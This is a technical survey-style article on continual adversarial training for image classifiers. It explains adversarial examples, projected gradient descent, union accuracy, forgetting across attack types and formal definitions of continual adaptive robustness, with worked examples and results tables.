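# Continual adversarial training and attack types absent from training

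## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and forgetting

Continual adversarial training is a method for keeping a machine-learning model reliable when people deliberately alter its inputs to make it fail. The developer trains the model on known kinds of alteration, called attacks, puts it into use, and trains it further each time someone discovers a new kind. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Training against a new attack can destroy the model's resistance to older ones, and much of the research tries to prevent that loss. Preventing it may or may not also protect the model against attacks that nobody has yet described.

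### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. For example, suppose a linear classifier takes an input with four coordinates, each between 0 and 1, multiplies them by the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and adds the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the classifier answers "cat". An attacker can lower the score by moving every coordinate by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The altered input (0.55, 0.55, 0.35, 0.45) scores −0.1, so the classifier answers "dog".

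Each of the four coordinates moved only slightly, but every move lowered the score, and together they lowered it by 0.2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of n coordinates can change by ε, and the weights have average size m, the score can shift by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of coordinates. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. With weights of size 1, shifting the score by 0.2 takes a change of only about 0.000065 per coordinate, far less than the 1/255 between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

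Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. Later measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the direction of such an attack than along a random direction. The four-coordinate example shows how small changes add up, but deep networks also have weaknesses of their own.

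### Attack spaces and attack procedures

*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "attack". The attack space is the set of altered inputs that an attacker may produce from a given input. In the example above, it contains every input in which each coordinate is within 0.05 of its original value. The attack procedure is the algorithm that searches this space. An ideal procedure would return the input with the highest loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Nobody can reliably find that input for a deep network, so real procedures approximate it.

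A model's measured robustness depends on how thoroughly the attack searches its space. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one CIFAR-10 model with three searches of the same attack space. The model classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step search, 50.0% under a seven-step search and 45.8% under a twenty-step search. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robustness over that space, since a better search may find errors that a weaker one missed.

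*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents nineteen attacks that all run the same search, each over a different set of hidden settings, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes drawn over a picture.

An attack space combines a type with a strength. Five groups of types recur in this research:

- An ℓ2 ball contains every image within a given straight-line distance of the original: the attacker may change any pixel values as long as the squared changes, added together, stay under a limit.
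- An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel value independently, each by up to the same fixed amount.
- StAdv, or spatial warping, moves pixels a short way along a smooth field of displacements and leaves their colours alone. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced it after observing that shifting a picture by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance and no visible difference.
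- ReColor, which Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, introduced as ReColorAdv, applies one smooth colour map to the whole image, so that all pixels of the same colour change alike.
- Weather and texture distortions overlay snow, fog, wood-grain rings or patterned noise, and the attacker optimises the details. In an earlier version of the Kaufmann paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that optimised snow was fainter than random snow and still exposed more errors.

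The sets of perturbations allowed under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits overlap, but neither contains the other. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, common limits are 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

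### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration, S for the set of allowed alterations and L for the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed alteration that maximizes the loss, and in the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

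The usual tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one operation:

next x = Π( current x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) )

The gradient gives the direction in each coordinate that raises the loss. The procedure takes a step of size α in that direction. If the step leaves the attack space, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point of that space.

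With a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.03, the first step moves the same "cat" input to (0.57, 0.53, 0.37, 0.43), which scores −0.02 and is already classified as "dog". A second step would put every coordinate 0.06 away from its starting value, so the projection cuts this back to 0.05. The search ends at (0.55, 0.55, 0.35, 0.45) with a score of −0.1. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst point within the limit.

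Training treats that point as an ordinary example with the label "cat" and adjusts the weights to lower its loss. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^−score), and a learning rate of 1, which is large but makes the change easy to see, the weights move from (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (1.29, −0.71, 1.18, −0.76). The altered input then scores about 0.39. No weight changed sign, so this input is still the worst point in its space, and the classifier now labels every point in that space "cat". Real training averages such updates over many examples from all classes, and it reruns the attack each time because the worst points move as the weights change.

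Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies computing the weight update at the allowed input with the highest loss, but its conditions fail for ordinary deep networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training. The method lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of these correctly, while a network of the same kind reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

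If the inner maximum is small for an input, no alteration in S can produce a large loss on that input. But the maximum is taken only over S, and the objective contains no term for alterations outside it. Any resistance a model shows to attacks outside S is a side effect of training.

### Clean, robust, average and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under one attack. For a list of attacks, average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies, and union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack on the list. The table shows five invented inputs and two attacks.

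| Input | Unaltered | Attack A | Attack B | Union of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Average accuracy is 50%, and union accuracy is 20%, half the lower of the two single-attack accuracies. The single-attack accuracies do not determine union accuracy. If the model had instead been right on inputs 1 and 3 under attack B, union accuracy would be 40% and every other figure would stay the same.

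Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider the union measure more natural for security, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works on each input. Average and union accuracy can differ widely for the same model. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ2 attacks and tested it on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor. Its average accuracy was 36.28%, but its union accuracy was 1.24%, mainly because its accuracy against StAdv alone was only 2.08%. For the benchmark *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues tested 16 defended models on nine attack types at 20 strengths each, and every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

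Even union accuracy measures robustness only to attackers who use one listed attack at a time. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that lightening or darkening a whole image and then changing each pixel slightly can produce images that neither alteration can produce alone, so a model could resist each alteration separately and still fail on the combination.

### Catastrophic forgetting

When a neural network learns one task and then another, its performance on the first often collapses. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that this happens because training on the new task changes weights that the old task depends on. Training on both tasks together avoids the problem because every update is then based on both. After decades of research on forgetting, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists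 learning tasks in sequence among the major unsolved problems of machine learning.

In continual adversarial training, the images and labels stay the same from one task to the next, but the attack space changes. Dai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the ℓ2-trained model in three rounds, each starting from the existing weights and using only the newest attack. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

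| Latest training | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| StAdv | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| ReColor | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

Fine-tuning on StAdv lowered the model's ℓ2 accuracy by 24 percentage points. The ℓ∞ round then erased most of the model's gains against StAdv, but it also restored ℓ2 accuracy to 70.53% without using any ℓ2 attacks. After training on all four attacks in turn, the model's union accuracy was hardly better than at the start.

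Both effects follow from a short calculation that *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) sets out. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the old and new losses with respect to the weights, and let training take a small step of size η against g_new. The old loss then changes by approximately

−η · (g_old · g_new)

If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, they point in broadly similar directions and the old loss falls too, but if it is negative, they point against each other and every step towards the new goal raises the old loss. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone does not involve measuring the old loss, so nothing in the procedure stops it from rising.

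Training against two attacks can push a model's weights in opposite directions when the attacks corrupt different features of the input. Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple data set with one strong feature that usually matches the label and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. Small ℓ∞ changes can overturn all the weak features at once but cannot flip the strong one, so a model must rely on the strong feature to resist them. A small rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the others, and resisting it requires the weak features instead. Fine-tuning an ℓ∞-robust model on rotations and shifts would therefore move weight off the feature that made it robust.

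In that data set, no classifier can do much better than guessing on average across the two attacks, whatever the order of training. Some losses therefore come from a conflict between the attacks. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) shows exactly which losses are avoidable in models where only the last, linear layer learns. An update does not harm the old task if it changes the weights only in directions that the old task's inputs never activate. If both tasks use the same direction but need different values along it, no update can fully serve the new task without some loss on the old one.

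Real images seem to lie between these cases. When Dai and colleagues repeated the StAdv round but trained on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image, ℓ2 accuracy fell to 57.07% instead of 45.45%, and StAdv accuracy was also higher, at 58.67%. Nearly half of the original drop was therefore avoidable without reducing robustness against the new attack.

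## What it means to stay robust as new attacks appear

Most defences against adversarial examples assume that the model will be trained once and will not be updated, which *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) calls the "one-shot assumption". Continual adversarial training drops this assumption, but researchers often describe the new goal loosely. For example, *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) aims to adapt to evolving attacks without forgetting earlier defences. This goal doesn't specify how much forgetting is acceptable, how fast the model must adapt, or how well it must perform against an attack before being trained on it. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes definitions that quantify each of these.

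### Knowledge sets

The defender's knowledge set at time t contains the attack spaces the defender knows at that time. The attacker has a separate set. Both sets can only grow, because neither side forgets attacks it already knows.

The attacker's and defender's sets of known attacks can grow at different times. When researchers publish a new attack, it enters both sets. When an attacker discovers one and keeps it secret, only the attacker's set grows. When the developer's security team finds a weakness first, only the defender's set grows, and the developer has a chance to fix the model before anyone exploits the weakness.

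Dai and colleagues (2024) describe robustness as a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender chooses a training method using only the attacks in the defender's set. The attacker, who may know that method, chooses attack procedures that search spaces in the attacker's set. The defender then deploys a model at each moment, possibly built from earlier ones. The defender wins if the model's errors on attacked inputs and on unaltered inputs both stay below chosen limits at every moment.

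Several older problems are special cases of this game:

| Problem | Defender's set | Attacker's set |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to one attack | One space, fixed | The same space |
| Robustness to several known attacks | Several spaces, fixed | The same spaces |
| One-off robustness to unforeseen attacks | Fixed | Fixed, but allows alterations outside every space the defender knows |
| Continual adaptive robustness | Can grow | Can grow, and may differ from the defender's |

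A developer could handle new attacks with older approaches, either by retraining the model from scratch on every known attack whenever the list grows or by training one broadly robust model and never updating it. Dai and colleagues (2025) consider both as baselines. Retraining is slow, and a model that is never updated keeps making many errors on attacks the developer has known about for months.

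Training speed matters because if training against a new attack takes a time t_A, the attacker has at least that long to use it against an unprepared model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dai and colleagues (2025), the slowest method of training from scratch on four attacks took 61 hours, while every round of fine-tuning took less than nine hours.

### Adversarial resilience and continual adaptive robustness

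Dai and colleagues (2024) propose that a defence should withstand the attacks it has already met and that its developer should be able to update it quickly against new ones. They call this goal adversarial resilience, and argue that robustness is too narrow a goal because it assumes a fixed model and gives no guidance on what to do after an attack succeeds. The developer may have to learn about a new attack from the altered inputs that reach the deployed model. These inputs may arrive without correct labels, and an attacker may have planted some of them to corrupt the update.

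Continual adaptive robustness is a simpler version of the same problem. The developer learns the attack space itself, for example from a published paper, and can run the attack on the whole labelled training set. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in between, where the developer gets only a few adversarial examples at each stage.

The definition of continual adaptive robustness uses three numbers. The tolerance δ_known limits the error in normal times, and the larger tolerance δ_unknown limits it when an attack is new. The grace period Δt is the time the defender has to recover. Dai and colleagues (2025) measure the loss of a model h over the defender's knowledge set K(t):

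L(h, t) = average over (x, y) of [ maximum over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y) ]

Here P is an attack that turns the input x, with label y, into an altered input, and ℓ is the loss on the model's answer. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L is simply 1 minus the union accuracy over the known attacks. At every time t after deployment, the current model must satisfy one of two limits:

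- L ≤ δ_unknown, if the defender discovered any attack less than Δt ago
- L ≤ δ_known, otherwise

### A timeline with three attacks

Suppose a developer sets δ_known at 0.50, δ_unknown at 0.80 and the grace period at 10 days. The developer and attackers both knew about attack A long before deployment on day 0. Researchers publish attack B on day 30. An attacker discovers attack C on day 50 and keeps it secret until the developer finds it on day 80. The error figures below are invented.

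| Day | Latest event | Error over the attacks the defender knows | Limit | Error on C while only the attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Deployment on day 0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |
| 31 | Publication of B on day 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | – |
| 45 | Update against B on day 36 | 0.45 | 0.50 | – |
| 60 | Attacker's discovery of C on day 50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 81 | Developer's discovery of C on day 80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | – |
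| 87 | Update against C on day 86 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – |
| 91 | End of the grace period on day 90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |

When B is published, the error rises from 0.35 to 0.75 although the model has not changed, because the score now includes an attack that was not used in training. The higher error is acceptable for ten days. The update on day 36 lowers the error to 0.45, so the model meets the stricter limit when that limit returns on day 40.

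The model fails in two ways on attack C. On day 81, before any training on C, its error is above even the looser limit. The update on day 86 brings the error under that limit, but at 0.60 it is still too high when the grace period ends.

During a grace period, the looser limit applies to every known attack, including old ones. Between days 30 and 40, the model's error on A could rise from 0.35 to 0.80, and the model would still meet the definition. If the developer learned of a new attack every eight days, a ten-day grace period would always be running, and the stricter limit would never apply.

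### Attacks that only the attacker knows

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the definition give different results for days 50 to 80. In the 2024 game, the model's error on attacks that the attacker knows and the defender does not must stay within the tolerance for unknown attacks. The error of 0.95 on C exceeds that tolerance of 0.80, so the defender is already losing on day 50. The 2025 definition counts only attacks in the defender's knowledge set, K(t), so the model has a passing score throughout those thirty days. That score does not change later, because K(t) contains only what the defender knew at time t.

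A developer who never found C could therefore satisfy the 2025 definition indefinitely while an attacker fooled the model on 95% of images. The developer in the table fails on day 80 only because someone looked for new attacks. Dai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they assume the defender can discover when a new attack exists. They add that recovering from an attack first found by an adversary would require a monitoring system that can detect the attack and reproduce it for training.

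The 2025 definition tests robustness to unseen attacks in one limited way. When the defender learns of an attack, the current model's error on it must already be within δ_unknown, even though the model was not trained on it. The definition is therefore a reasonable fit for attacks that researchers publish before anyone uses them. It cannot represent attacks that stay secret, or harm done before the defender learns of an attack.

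The 2024 version can represent both, but the defender cannot check whether the model meets the extra condition, because measuring the error on an attack requires having the attack. An outside examiner can simulate this situation by withholding some attacks from the developer, but only attacks the examiner already knows.

Neither version describes how the knowledge sets grow. The definitions don't specify how often new attacks appear, how much they can differ from old ones, or how long attackers keep them secret. Anyone who wants to predict a model's robustness next year has to add assumptions about these.

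### The tolerances are targets

The defender chooses δ_known and δ_unknown, and the definition doesn't guarantee that any training method can meet them. Dai and colleagues (2024) leave open whether adversarial resilience is feasible. Claiming that a model "achieves continual adaptive robustness" therefore means little without the values of δ_known and δ_unknown. If δ_unknown is 1, every model meets it, including one that misclassifies every attacked image.

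The ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier classified 2.08% of images correctly under StAdv. If its developer had just learned of StAdv, the model would have met the definition only with δ_unknown at about 0.98 or higher, which is worse than the 0.90 error of random guessing among ten equally common classes.

The stricter target also becomes harder to meet over time. Adding an attack to the list can raise a fixed model's worst-case error but never lower it, while δ_known stays the same. If two known attacks conflict, as in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data set, it may be impossible for any classifier to meet a low δ_known. The definition includes no way to drop an old attack that no one uses any more.

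### Average, worst-case and composed attacks

The 2025 definition scores each input by the worst known attack on it. The 2024 game leaves this choice open, and Dai and colleagues (2024) give three options. The average and worst-case objectives correspond to average and union accuracy, but measure error instead. The composed objective lets the attacker apply several attacks to the same input, each to the result of the previous one.

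A model can completely forget how to resist one attack and still have an acceptable average error. Suppose its error is 0.30 under each of nine attacks and 1.00 under a tenth. Its average error is 0.37, which is within a tolerance of 0.50, yet an attacker who uses the tenth attack succeeds every time. With k attacks, each counts for only 1/k of the average, so a failure on one attack affects the score less as the list grows. An average makes sense if the attacks are mutually exclusive situations that occur equally often. Against a deliberate attacker, the worst-case objective is more informative, and it gives this model an error of 1.00.

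Neither of these objectives covers combinations of attacks. The linear classifier described earlier, whose four weights are all 1 or −1, gives its "cat" input a score of 0.1. Suppose one attack can move every coordinate by up to 0.02, lowering the score by at most 0.08, and another can move a single coordinate by up to 0.07, lowering the score by at most 0.07. Neither attack alone can make the score negative, so the average and worst-case errors on this input are both 0. Applied in turn, the attacks can lower the score by 0.15, to −0.05, so the classifier answers "dog" and the error under the composed attack is 1.

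A combination of two known attacks can therefore be an unseen attack. The composed objective includes such combinations in the score without anyone having to discover a new attack, but it takes a lot of computation. Four attacks, each used once, can be applied in 24 orders, and ten attacks in more than 3.6 million. The formula in the 2024 paper also lets the attacker repeat an attack, which can push the input past that attack's usual strength limit.

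All three objectives average over inputs, so the score can stay the same while the set of safe inputs changes. If a model fails on 45 of 100 images both before and after an update, as many as 45 images that were safe before may now be vulnerable. *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* addresses this by constraining fine-tuning to keep robustness on inputs where no attack had succeeded before the update.

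A stricter definition of retention would track individual attacks. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), D_t is the set of attacks that the defence stops in round t, and retention means that D_t is contained in D_{t+1}, so the defence never loses protection it has gained. A separate condition requires the defender to repair every reported vulnerability by the next round. The model assumes both conditions, so it shows what would follow from them but not that any training method meets them.

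### New classes under a fixed attack

"Continual learning" more often refers to models that learn new classes or tasks over time. Several papers combine this with adversarial training, and their titles can sound as if they are about new attacks. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) taught a model the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each. They used an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8/255 at every stage. They kept only 2,000 images from earlier stages, and the model lost robustness on the old classes as it learned new ones.

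An existing continual-learning method had zero accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Adding adversarial training raised its accuracy to 16.71%. Bai and colleagues then added blends of old-class and new-class images that were hard for the model to classify under attack, which raised accuracy to 19.74%.

Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, found that adversarial training can accelerate forgetting in this setting. They measure forgetting as the drop, in percentage points, from the model's best accuracy on each earlier task to its final accuracy on that task, averaged across those tasks. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2025) report a test of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, again with two classes at a time and a limit of 8/255. Forgetting on attacked images was 68.39 points, and their method reduced it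 to 48.29.

In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) consider a harder case in which the developer cannot revisit any old data. Their method restricts each weight update to directions that barely change the network's outputs on the old images or the sensitivity of those outputs to small changes in the input. Störk analysed the same idea for a single linear layer, and this method applies it to deep networks.

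In all this work the images and labels change while the attack space stays the same, the reverse of continual adaptive robustness. A model that remembers how to recognise cats under small pixel changes may still fail when someone warps the picture. New attack procedures can also leave the attack space unchanged. Dai and colleagues (2025) point out that the closest earlier work to theirs, *Continual adversarial defense* (2023), adapts a model to a sequence of ℓ∞ attacks that differ only in how they search that space.

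The two problems also differ in what causes forgetting. A model that learns new classes may lose old ones because the developer has deleted or can no longer use the old images. A developer facing new attacks usually still has the whole training set and can rerun every known attack on it. The main obstacles to staying robust to old attacks are the computation this takes and any real conflict between defending against different attacks.

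## How continual training keeps robustness to earlier attacks

A developer who still has the training images and can run every known attack can limit forgetting by mixing old attacks into the training on each new one. Dai and colleagues (2025) developed continual robust training for this situation. It combines this mixing with a penalty on how far an attack can change the model's outputs. Of five other defences published between 2023 and 2026, most are designed to work with less, for example ten attacked images per class or no stored data.

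### Training, fine-tuning and the penalty

Continual robust training has two phases. Before deployment, the developer trains the model for 100 passes through the training set against the attacks known at the time, which in the experiments means a single attack. After each new discovery, the developer fine-tunes the current model for ten passes, with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the initial 0.1. Both phases solve the same problem:

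minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ ℓ(h(x_adv), y) + λ · max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

h(x) is the model's logits, the raw class scores that determine its answer. C(x) is the space of the attack the developer has chosen for this image, x_adv is the altered image the attack produces, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The loss ℓ on the altered image is the ordinary adversarial training loss. The penalty is the largest straight-line distance the attack can move the logits from their values on the unaltered image.

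During fine-tuning, the developer also has to decide which known attack to use on which images. Dai and colleagues compared three strategies:

- **Newest only.** Every image gets the new attack, and the model never sees the old ones again.
- **Worst case.** The developer runs every known attack on every image and trains on whichever altered copy has the highest loss. The work grows with the number of known attacks.
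- **Sampling by error.** Each small batch of images gets one attack, drawn at random with a probability proportional to the model's recent loss under it. Croce and Hein proposed this in 2022 for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. The work per batch stays about the same however long the list grows.

For example, if the running loss is 0.30 under ℓ2 and 0.45 under StAdv, sampling by error uses ℓ2 for 40% of batches and StAdv for 60%. If the model starts to forget ℓ2, its loss under ℓ2 rises, and ℓ2 attacks are sampled more often. Fine-tuning on the newest attack does not bring back earlier attacks when the model starts to forget them.

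The penalty can be large even when the model classifies an image correctly. Suppose a two-class model gives an unaltered picture of a cat the logits (5, 0), for "cat" and "dog", and an attack can lower them to (2, 0). The model still classifies the altered picture correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of only 0.13, but the logits have moved by 3, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty adds 1.5. Training therefore continues to reduce the attack's influence on images that the model already classifies correctly. The penalty is useful only alongside the classification loss, because a model that gave every image the same logits would have a penalty of zero.

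Computing the penalty takes a second search, for the input that moves the logits most. Dai and colleagues used ten steps to find x_adv but, to save time, only one for this search. They chose this penalty because they had proved that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far those attacks can move its logits.

### Results on four attacks in sequence

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-28-10, a common image network. Training before deployment covered ℓ2 attacks, and StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor then arrived one at a time. The table gives union accuracy (%) over the attacks known after each round and the hours each round took.

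| Choice of attack | Penalty | ℓ2 and StAdv | With ℓ∞ | With ReColor | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | No | 41.05 | 7.95 | 2.49 | 2.78, 1.57, 3.11 |
| Worst case | No | 51.32 | 35.18 | 36.02 | 4.00, 5.62, 8.45 |
| Sampling by error | No | 48.13 | 28.96 | 29.44 | 2.40, 2.27, 2.34 |
| Newest only | Yes | 55.04 | 36.66 | 19.20 | 4.24, 2.26, 4.24 |
| Sampling by error | Yes | 55.83 | 35.68 | 34.92 | 3.47, 2.87, 3.35 |

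Training on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 69.70% to 45.45% without the penalty, but only from 69.84% to 62.22% with it.

The penalty during fine-tuning does not fully explain this, because the penalised model had also trained with the penalty before deployment. When StAdv was introduced, that model already classified 48.23% of StAdv images correctly, compared with 2.08% for the other model. It had less to learn, which may have helped it keep more of its ℓ2 robustness.

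The penalty also did not prevent forgetting when the model trained only on the newest attack. StAdv accuracy fell from 61.50% to 47.33% in the ℓ∞ round and to 25.77% in the ReColor round. Rehearsal made a larger difference. When training combined the penalty with rehearsal that sampled by error, the final model had 58.50% accuracy under StAdv, down from 65.14% just after it learned that attack. Its ℓ2 accuracy was 68.14%, less than two points below the starting value.

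When the developer rehearses old attacks, the penalty seems to improve initial robustness to StAdv more than it limits later losses. Without the penalty, sampling by error reached only 54.27% on StAdv in the first round and then lost 9.46 points by the end, compared with a loss of 6.64 points with the penalty. Most of the final gap of nearly 14 points between the two was therefore present after the first round. Worst-case fine-tuning lost the least on StAdv, only 1.14 points, without any penalty.

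Most of the fall in union accuracy over the sequence also has causes other than forgetting. A longer list of attacks gives an attacker more chances, and ℓ∞ attacks are hard for this model even when it has just trained on them. After the last round of sampling with the penalty, ℓ∞ accuracy was 36.39% and union accuracy was 34.92%, so only about 1.5% of images withstood ℓ∞ but failed under at least one of the other three attacks.

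### The penalty before and after deployment

To separate the two uses of the penalty, Dai and colleagues ran further tests on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. They took models trained without the penalty on one of twelve attacks, then fine-tuned each on a second attack, both with and without the penalty. This gave 144 pairs of attacks, including some in which the second was a stronger version of the first.

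Adding the penalty only during fine-tuning usually raised union accuracy over the two attacks. The gain was 8.66 points when a StAdv-trained model was fine-tuned on a kaleidoscope-like distortion, and 7.85 points when an ℓ2-trained model was fine-tuned on snow. But accuracy on the first attack rose for some pairs of attacks and fell for others, and it generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞. Accuracy on unaltered images also tended to fall. The gains in union accuracy across these pairs are therefore not good evidence that the penalty by itself preserves robustness to the first attack.

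Using the penalty only before deployment also helped. Models initially trained with it generally had higher union accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on a second attack. For at least some pairs of attacks, a version that needs less computation also works before deployment. It measures how far random noise moves the logits, without searching for the worst input. During fine-tuning, however, the noise version lowered union accuracy for many pairs. A developer short of computing time could use the noise version before deployment and the full penalty for updates.

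### Comparison with training from scratch

The alternative to fine-tuning is to train a new model on all known attacks together. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image gave a union accuracy of 37.44%, compared with 34.92% for sampled fine-tuning with the penalty. Fine-tuning gave a higher average accuracy (58.85% compared with 54.18%) and took 26.86 hours, including initial training, while the worst-attack training took 61.09 hours. Training from scratch on a randomly chosen attack for each batch took only 13.15 hours, but its union accuracy was 30.76%.

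Worst-case fine-tuning without the penalty took 26.75 hours in total, almost the same as the penalised method, and its union accuracy was higher, at 36.02%. The penalised method spent more of its time before deployment, when a delay does less harm, and its updates were faster. The appendix lists 11.15 hours for the penalised initial training instead of 17.17, which would reduce the penalised method's total to about 21 hours.

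Dai and colleagues also tested a second attack order (ℓ∞, StAdv, ReColor, ℓ2), and ran both orders on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The table shows the final union accuracy over all four attacks after ten-pass updates.

| Images and first attack | From scratch, worst case | Fine-tuning, worst case | Fine-tuning, sampled | Fine-tuning, sampled with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
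| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 37.44 | 36.02 | 29.44 | 34.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.44 | 41.48 | 37.23 | 38.24 |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 55.31 | 41.40 | 36.31 | 42.62 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 55.31 | 54.19 | 50.55 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 18.74 | 14.55 | 10.57 | 8.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 19.15 | 18.61 | 15.83 | 15.96 |

Training from scratch was best in every row except the second. The penalty improved sampled fine-tuning by one to six points in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNette rows, but on CIFAR-100 it made the result worse in one order and hardly changed it in the other. Worst-case fine-tuning without the penalty beat sampled fine-tuning with it in five of the six rows. Worst-case fine-tuning with the penalty wasn't tested on any of these sequences, so the table doesn't show whether the combination would do better still.

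The order of attacks mattered as much as the method. Every fine-tuning strategy did better when ℓ∞ came first. On ImageNette, the model that began with ℓ2 and used sampling with the penalty ended at 81.30% on ℓ2 and 69.35% on StAdv, about as good as the model trained from scratch. But it reached only 43.13% on ℓ∞, compared with 56.94% for the model trained from scratch. It kept its earlier robustness but failed to learn a hard attack introduced late. Extending each update from ten passes to 25 raised ℓ∞ accuracy by only about two points. Starting with the hardest known attack looks sensible on this evidence, although Dai and colleagues leave the choice of first attack open.

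To meet the definition of continual adaptive robustness in the first CIFAR-10 sequence, sampling with the penalty needs a tolerance δ_known of about 0.65 and a grace period of 3.5 hours, the length of its slowest update. Worst-case fine-tuning needs the same tolerance and a grace period of 8.5 hours. Worst-case training from scratch also needs a tolerance of about 0.65, but its slowest run, on three attacks, took 79 hours. In this sequence, continual robust training therefore mainly speeds up recovery to a similar level of robustness. That level is still low, as the model misclassifies about two in three images when the attacker can choose among the known attacks.

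### Replaying images or imitating the previous model

Continual robust training assumes that the developer can generate as many examples of old attacks as needed. Some developers have only a limited collection of attacked images, or cannot keep old data for legal reasons. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that gets 1,000 images for each new attack and can store 1,000 images from earlier rounds.

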